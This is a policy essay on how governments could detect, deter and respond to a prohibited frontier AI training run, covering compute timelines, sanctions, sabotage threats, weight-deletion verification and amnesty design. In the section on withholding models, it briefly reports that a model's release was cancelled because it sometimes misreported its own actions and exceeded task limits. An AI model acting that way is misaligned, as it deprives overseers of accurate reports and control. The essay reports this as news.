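*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that sixteen chips would take two years to reach its training limit, assuming a less precise number format that roughly doubles their speed. It also assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed, which it calls realistic but optimistic. At a third of maximum speed, 10,000 chips would need 3.5 days. These times exclude preparation, such as collecting data and connecting the chips.

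The draft's procedure for settling disputes is slower than the fastest of these runs. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then approves an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the Council decides instantly, this takes six days, long enough for about 3,900 chips to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. A member could instead request an inspection at once, without first asking for an explanation. If the Council approved it immediately, inspectors would enter after a day, when 10,000 chips would have done 43% of the computation needed to reach that threshold.

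The five-day deadline is half as long as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the draft's commentary says it may still be too long. But a shorter deadline would not help much if the next step is sanctions, which usually take months or years to cause economic harm. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran's oil exports took more than a year to fall by four-fifths.

A threat of sanctions can work before the sanctions do any harm, because the target only has to expect them. But governments still need time to change their minds. South Korea took about four months after the first American request to give up its reprocessing plant. In May 1998, the United States had about two weeks to persuade Pakistan not to test nuclear weapons, and failed.

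On this evidence, a threat first made after training starts could still prevent a run that lasts several months, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. If the run lasts about three weeks, such as 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, the other governments would need to agree on their terms before it starts. If it lasts a few days, they can only bargain over the finished model. Using more chips shortens even the largest runs; a million H100s would complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

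Halting a long run also prevents only part of the harm. Developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds, so a government that stops on day 60 of 116 still has a partly trained model.

The time needed to train a dangerous model may matter most, and it could be much longer than the time needed to reach the legal limit. If danger began at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a government with 10,000 chips would break the rule on its third day but need more than three years to train a dangerous model. Other governments would be too late to prevent the violation but could still demand a halt. Nobody knows where danger begins, as the draft acknowledges, and it sets a low limit for that reason.

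### When others would notice

If a government expels inspectors from a declared data centre and starts training there, the rest of the world knows almost at once, but if it uses an undeclared site, other governments first have to find the site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres larger than about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 H100s would draw. The figure rests on a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. The study does not establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. The draft agreement gives a similar figure for the size of site that intelligence services could probably locate.

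A site with 1,000 chips, well below the threshold, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so satellites alone cannot enforce the draft's limit. They are more useful against the largest runs, because a government would need about 32,000 chips, more than three times the threshold, to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. The runs that last long enough for a threat to work are therefore also the easiest to locate.

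After a data centre has been found, inspectors or monitoring equipment would still have to identify the forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of the work done in them would be lawful under any of the proposed limits.

### Why a government that has started would hurry

Sanctions can give a government a reason to finish a prohibited training run it has already started. In the earlier worked example, a finished capability was worth 10 to the government and cost 4 to complete from where it stood. Suppose other governments impose sanctions costing it 8 as soon as they discover an attempt, but never enforce a demand to give up the model. A government that expects this will not start, because it would lose 2 overall.

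But if it starts anyway and others discover the run when finishing would cost only 1 more, it should finish. Finishing gains it 10 − 1 = 9, and it faces the same sanctions whether it finishes or stops. Raising the sanctions from 8 to 80 would make no difference at that point.

Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence. If robbery and murder carried the same sentence, a robber would have less reason to spare a witness. The Glenn Amendment had the same weakness, since it set one penalty however many devices a country tested. India incurred the sanctions with its first three tests in 1998, so the law gave it no reason to cancel the other two it said it had planned.

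The draft agreement could strengthen the incentive to finish, because it permits force more clearly against a run under way than against a finished model. A government that expects interference would also want to finish quickly. If outside pressure or sabotage has a 3% chance of ending the run on any given day, a 116-day run has only a 3% chance of finishing. Doubling the number of chips cuts the run to 58 days and raises the chance to 17%. A 2.3-day run has a 93% chance. The government therefore does better to gather chips before training than to start early with fewer.

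### Penalties before the run

If a government gathers its chips first, others can respond before training begins. The draft agreement counts preparatory steps as dangerous activities, so a government that connects more than sixteen H100s outside a declared site breaks the rules before it trains anything. Governments must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Acquiring thousands of chips normally takes far longer than a short training run. A government would also give up much less by declaring its chips than by deleting a model, as South Korea gave up little by cancelling an unbuilt plant.

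Closing a site to inspectors would be a clearer warning than buying chips, but it might come very late. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002 and claimed to have extracted its plutonium about four months later. A government with 10,000 chips already in place could pass the draft's limit 2.3 days after expelling inspectors, so the penalty for expelling them would have to start automatically.

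The penalty for closing a site would also have to be lighter than the penalty for completing a run, because a government already facing the full penalty would have nothing more to lose by training. In the example above, sanctions for finishing would have to cost over 9 more than sanctions for stopping.

Punishing preparation is difficult mainly because chips have many lawful uses. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence. Mistaken sanctions are at least easier to reverse than a mistaken attack. But a country that is repeatedly punished for innocent purchases may decide that it gains little by obeying the rule.

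### Sanctions announced in advance

Governments could agree on sanctions before any violation, so that they do not have to negotiate them during a run. Miller's findings on nuclear programmes support penalties that states know about before they start a programme. A published schedule could set a modest penalty for a government that halts and readmits inspectors, increase it for every day that training continues, and make it much heavier once the run is complete. This would give the government a reason to stop at every stage of the run.

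A published schedule also lets the target prepare. Russia, for example, could have moved its reserves if it had expected a freeze, and a government planning a prohibited training run could stockpile chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would make a second run harder, but the government would already have the chips for the first. If it had enough for both, it would have less to fear from an embargo, which is another reason to watch for hoarding.

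### More time between the decision and the model

Breakout time, the measure governments used for Iran's uranium, can also describe how long a state would need to train a forbidden model. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb. To make a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP take at least as long, other governments would have to limit a country to about 63 H100s that it could use for training. Ordinary AI services need far more chips than that.

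A higher limit takes longer to break, but it allows more powerful models. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about 231 days. Both proposals also cap how fast a group of chips may compute. At Miotti's cap of 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same run would take more than three years. Other governments would have less time to respond if the violator could connect several permitted groups of chips and use them together.

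Scher and colleagues' draft would let the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a large surplus. Its commentary mentions stronger measures that the text leaves out:

- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large groups of chips
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval
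- data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

Dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. The draft does not require this, so that people can keep the benefits of current AI. It does require a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving, but a government willing to break the training limit might ignore the notice period too.

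A shut-off switch would work quickly enough to stop a short training run, because it does not depend on the violator changing its mind. But governments would have to trust their rivals not to misuse it, and a country that expected to use its chips for a prohibited run would have a strong reason to refuse the switch.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose another way to stop a run without the violator's consent. They argue that states should deter a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They also recommend agreed escalation steps, talks about which activities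 would provoke a response, and inspections.

Sanctions make a finished model less valuable to its owner, whereas sabotage makes the owner less likely to get one. In the worked example, a government that must spend 4 to gain 10 should not start if it sees more than a 60% chance of losing the run, even without sanctions. When only 1 remains to be spent, it should continue unless that chance is above 90%. The threat of sabotage therefore also weakens as a run nears completion, but successful sabotage stops the run whatever the government wants.

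RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) dispute in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that such a threat would deter a state. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. If it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. This suggests that the threat would delay a determined government, but not that it would deter one, and the protected data centres would be harder to sabotage.

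Timing is a problem for sabotage as well. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as a reason to intervene. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft agreement, objects that this process could play out within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could set an earlier threshold if necessary. A limit on training computation is one such threshold, with the advantage that inspectors can measure it.

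AI Frontiers argues that rivals probably would not see the danger accurately enough to act on it. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may attack a harmless project, and one that fears such an attack may strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but they argue that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. Even so, governments' mistakes do more harm under a policy that prepares them to attack than under a policy of sanctions.

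Some critics do not believe that states would or could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND critics, says that the basic threat "just isn't credible", given what either country could hit without using nuclear weapons. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could eventually leave missile strikes as the only threat. Between nuclear-armed states, that threat would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous to carry out.

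*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND proposal, is instead meant to discourage conflict over AI by making the companies and infrastructure behind it more resilient. If that succeeded, states would have less reason to attack one another's data centres. It would also be harder to stop a prohibited training run by sabotage, so an agreement limiting training would have to rely more on inspections and sanctions.

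Sabotage and sanctions could work together against a short run. If sabotage delayed a 2.3-day run by three months, other governments would have time to threaten sanctions and the target would have time to reconsider. But the target might stop cooperating with inspectors, as Iran did after the attacks of June 2025, and other governments would know less about what it still had.

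## What can be demanded once the forbidden model exists

Suppose a major power secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in the draft agreement. The training run uses 100,000 H100 chips for 116 days, and other governments find out a month after it ends. The model falls well short of superintelligence but is better than any lawful model at AI research and at breaking into computers. Its weights fill about 1 terabyte (TB), the size *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives for the largest openly available models.

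The scenario is invented, so any claim about what its governments would do is inferred from the earlier cases and technical research. The other governments could make five demands, listed roughly in order of how much the violator would lose by meeting them.

| Demand | What the state loses | Can others check compliance? | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy the model | Sales and influence | Public services, yes; secret use, hardly | Minutes |
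| Do not train it further | Improvements and a successor | Large runs only, with monitors present | Hours |
| Admit monitors | Secrecy | Yes, at known sites | A day |
| Surrender chips | Later runs and some lawful AI services | Yes, for chips on record | Months or years |
| Delete the weights | The model | No known method | Minutes if a copy survives, otherwise 116 days on the same chips |

The order would change if the other governments demanded all 100,000 chips, because losing every chip would be worse for the state than losing the model.

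### Withholding a model

Two events in the United States in 2026 show how withholding a model differs from destroying it.

On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The company switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Officials reportedly feared that adversaries could get around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the evidence showed only one narrow weakness. As Bracy describes it, the order restricted access and did not require Anthropic to destroy anything. The company could restore the service as soon as the government allowed it.

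In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Neither NDTV Profit nor Mediafax mentions deleting the model. A company that cancels a release can still use the model internally and train a better version from it.

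The violator in the scenario could withhold or restore its model just as quickly. Customers would notice if a public service resumed, but outsiders might not notice an intelligence agency running the model on its own machines. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Sixteen H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, could hold 1 TB of weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of such a group at about $500,000 in 2025. This is the largest group it allows outside a declared site.

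A promise not to deploy the model therefore removes most of the danger that comes from millions of people using it, but very little of the danger that comes from the government using it to attack foreign networks or design a successor.

### Stopping further training

Developers usually train a new model further to make it better at particular tasks, and this can take far less computation than the original run. The draft agreement leaves up to 10²² FLOP unsupervised, a fifty-thousandth of the run in the scenario. Inspectors could therefore hope to prevent large improvements, but not small ones.

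One way to check for a forbidden run is to account for the time that chips spend working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and outsiders verify the entries, for example by rerunning part of the work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a forbidden run.

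Inspectors would have little margin for error in ruling out another run above the draft's limit. In 30 days, 100,000 chips work for 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors could not explain 1% of that time, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in it, at the speed assumed in the previous section, which would be enough for such a run. But at that rate, the unexplained time would take more than 30 years to add up to a second run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same accounting could rule out a successor on that scale.

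### Admitting monitors

Monitors would learn some of what the violator wants to keep secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. A military that believes its chips are crucial to its power, for example, will not want inspectors to know where all of them are. A government that trained the forbidden model for its armed forces would probably resist monitors more than one that trained it for commercial use.

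Researchers are trying to reduce this cost. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes putting devices on the network cables to compute a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The monitors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must produce the original data in a secure facility that reveals only the answer both sides agreed it could give. The proposal, still a working draft, aims for a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware.

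Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre by wire. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Random checks could work well against large transfers. If the violator sent the weights out in 1,000 pieces and monitors checked one transfer in a hundred, the monitors would have a better than 99.99% chance of checking at least one piece. Guards would still be needed to stop someone from carrying out a disk. The monitors also could not detect a copy made before they arrived, and in the scenario the violator has had a month to make one.

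Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that operators could probably get around monitoring by chips or attached devices until research advances. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A 116-day run on 100,000 chips would probably involve many people, so whistleblowers might help establish what happened. They would be less likely to reveal a hidden copy of the weights, because a few trusted officials could hide one.

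A government can expel monitors in a day, as North Korea did in 2002, but the monitors will still know what they learned about its chips, its staff and how the model was trained.

### Surrendering chips

The surrender of chips would be the hardest of the five demands to undo. If the violator kept only 1,000 of its 100,000 H100s, a second training run of the same size would take 32 years. But those 1,000 chips could still run about 60 copies of the model at once.

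Inspectors can count the chips a government hands over and compare the number with sales records, but they cannot be sure that none remain elsewhere. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal record.

How long the loss would last depends on whether the violator could buy or make replacements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, notes that chips wear out and become obsolete. A government without a supply of new chips would grow weaker over time, even if it had hidden some. A major power with its own chip factories could recover sooner.

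### Why deletion is harder to prove than disarmament

Inspectors could eventually account for South Africa's uranium because handing over uranium reduces a government's stock by the same amount. But a government can hand over a copy of a model's weights and still keep the model.

Ordinary training also produces many copies of the weights. Barnett explains that many groups of chips hold the weights at the same time, and that developers save other versions along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole run might not account for every copy, because someone could recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

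Part of the difficulty, as Harack and colleagues note, is that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it but cannot easily prove that it lacks one. They propose, in part, accounting for something finite, such as computing power. If inspectors can explain most of a country's chip use, little is left for forbidden work. This helps with training, which needs thousands of chips, but storing a trained model needs none, and 1 TB of weights fits on an ordinary disk.

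Engineers can come closer to proving that a particular machine no longer holds a model. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports tests in which an inspector sends the machine a starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. Recalculating the numbers would take longer than that, so a machine that answers in time must have stored them, which leaves no room in its memory for anything else.

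The engineers erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a small Raspberry Pi computer, along with an attached disk. From tests on larger hardware, samdorey estimates that the method would take about 43 minutes on one unit of a modern AI server, not counting its disks. Erasing 15 TB of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours.

The inspector would have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, since the operator could otherwise move the weights from one to another. Some memory also has to hold the wiping software. Samdorey expects to reduce this to less than 1 gigabyte, but 1,000 machines that each kept that much could together hold about 1 terabyte. Above all, the test doesn't cover machines the inspector has never seen.

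A perfect deletion would also lose value as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at the lower rate, the violator could train an equivalent model with a ninth of the computation, so the same chips would need 13 days instead of 116. At the higher rate, they would need less than an hour. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has fallen far more slowly. Within about six years at the lower rate, or 18 months at the higher one, training an equally capable model would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP and so would be legal, unless governments lowered the limit.

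If other governments demanded deletion, only an honest government would therefore lose its model, and the others could not tell it from a dishonest one. Iraq was in a similar position after it secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991. If the other governments refused to lift sanctions without proof of deletion, the violator would have almost no prospect of relief and, under the earlier model of costs, almost no reason to comply.

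### If the violator publishes the weights

The violator might put the weights on the internet. Thousands of people could then download them, and the violator could not delete their copies. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further if the violator gave them only to a few allies, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Once a model's weights are published, deleting the original no longer eliminates the model. A government that expected heavy sanctions until it deleted its model might therefore publish the weights to make the demand pointless. It would lose exclusive use of the model, but other governments could then demand only that it give up chips and accept monitors. To discourage publication, they could announce a heavier penalty for publishing the weights than for keeping them secret. They would have to hold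 back some sanctions to be able to impose it.

### What other governments can cut off

The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team:

- American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of them.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.
- Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need.

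An embargo on chips or equipment would limit the violator's next model but do little about the finished one. Cutting off rented computing would work faster, because the owner of a foreign data centre can end the violator's access at once. But this works only if the violator relies on such data centres, and a government planning a forbidden training run would probably avoid them. Financial sanctions would put pressure on the whole economy, as they did in Iran, but they would cost the countries imposing them more if the violator had a large economy and close ties to their banks.

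The available economic threats would also depend on the violator. If China were the violator, nearly all the countries that supply advanced chips and equipment would be on the opposing side. But the United States has already restricted many of those supplies, and China is trying to make its own chips. If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands could in theory withhold machines, Taiwan could withhold chip production, and South Korea could withhold memory. They would probably hesitate, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support and all three need access to the American market.

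Either country could also retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in motors and electronics. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon halted production because they could not get rare earth magnets. The United States could withhold chips, cloud computing and access to its AI models.

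The June order gave other countries an idea of what losing access would mean. Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who complained that hospitals and researchers in Britain had lost a model they were testing because a foreign government switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation which depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Governments that rely on the violator's AI services would have a reason to stay out of a coalition against it, because the violator could cut off their access.

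The threat of retaliation would make sanctions harder to sustain. In the earlier example, removing a finished capability was already worth less to the sender than the trade it lost, and retaliation would add to that loss. The violator could also concentrate its retaliation on the coalition members with the most to lose, hoping they would drop out.

But using these levers gives others a reason to find alternatives. Earlier in June the European Commission had proposed measures to build up Europe's own chip, AI and cloud industries, and the order to Anthropic strengthened the case for them. An embargo would give the violator a similar reason, so the threat of one might become less effective each time governments carried it out.

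### Relief that both sides could believe

Relief would be most credible if it depended on actions that inspectors can observe. The other governments could restore trade in stages as the violator brought its chips to monitored sites, let inspectors stay and did not publish the weights. They could also demand that the violator delete the model, but not make relief conditional on it. A false claim of deletion would then be a further violation, which a whistleblower might expose.

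The value of relief also depends on its form. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests attracting countries to the agreement by offering access to its members' computing centres for beneficial uses, and a violator could receive the same offer. But the members could withdraw that access overnight, so a government that remembered the June order might not value it highly. Chips delivered to the violator would be a more dependable reward because the senders could not easily take them back, but the violator could use them for another forbidden run. A compromise would be to install new chips in data centres on the violator's own territory, where the senders could not easily reclaim them but foreign monitors could keep the violator from using them in secret.

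If China were the violator, it could reasonably doubt that accepting monitors would lead the United States to lift its existing chip restrictions, because those restrictions also serve military and economic aims.

### Four ways to respond

Governments that want sanctions to force the model's deletion can argue that it remains dangerous for as long as anyone can run it. A limit on chips or a promise not to deploy leaves the weights in place for a future leader to use. Leaders and interests can also change, as they did in South Africa, and a standing demand for deletion would give a later government terms it could accept. But the governments imposing the sanctions could not confirm that the model had been deleted, so they might end up with sanctions that never achieve their purpose and that they cannot justify lifting.

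Containment does not require the violator to give anything up, because other governments can simply refuse to sell it chips. Each chip they withhold reduces the number of copies it can run or the size of its next model. But a copy on sixteen chips could still do serious harm, and algorithmic progress would make the violator's remaining chips more useful every year. Barnett argues that containing a catastrophically dangerous model would require monitoring even small groups of chips. Open-ended sanctions would also leave the violator little incentive to cooperate with monitors.

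A government could instead use sanctions mainly to warn others (norm signalling). The violator would keep its model, but other governments would see that breaking the limit leads to sanctions. Miller's evidence on nuclear programmes suggests that such warnings work best on countries that depend heavily on the country imposing the sanctions. A few rich countries could copy a training run of this size, and they may be less dependent than the countries Miller studied. The sanctions would also have to cost the violator more than the model is worth, or they could encourage other governments to break the limit. If they ended after three years, as most of the nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan did, some governments might be willing to accept them.

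Under an amnesty, a government that admits to a run before others discover it would receive lighter treatment. In return, the government might keep the model in a single data centre under joint monitoring and share the benefits, for example in medical research. Scher and Thiergart see promise in a similar way of monitoring a model in use, with strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre that outsiders watch closely. The government might still have a hidden copy, but it would have less reason to use it if it could use the model openly. Other governments would also learn from the disclosure what the model can do and could prepare their defences.

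An amnesty could lead a government to train a forbidden model because it expects to be forgiven. The earlier worked example shows how narrow the range is between an amnesty that nobody accepts and one that encourages violations. In that example, a finished capability was worth 10 to the government, finishing it cost 4, and the government saw a 0.6 chance of sanctions that would cost it 12. Suppose the government loses *X* under the amnesty by giving up secrecy and sharing the benefits.

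After finishing in secret, the government expects to lose 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 by staying silent, so it will confess only if *X* is below 7.2. Before starting, it can plan to finish and then confess, which brings it 10 − 4 − *X* and is profitable if *X* is below 6. To attract confessions without encouraging new runs, the amnesty therefore has to set *X* between 6 and 7.2. If the chance of sanctions fell to 0.5, the expected penalty for staying silent would be 6, and no value of *X* would achieve both.

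A permanent amnesty is therefore safe only where the threat of sanctions would already deter most governments. It could still help a government that misjudged the threat, changed its leadership or discovered that one of its companies had broken the rules. An amnesty limited to runs completed before a fixed date would avoid much of the problem, because nobody could start a new run and still qualify, but only if other governments believed that no second amnesty would follow.
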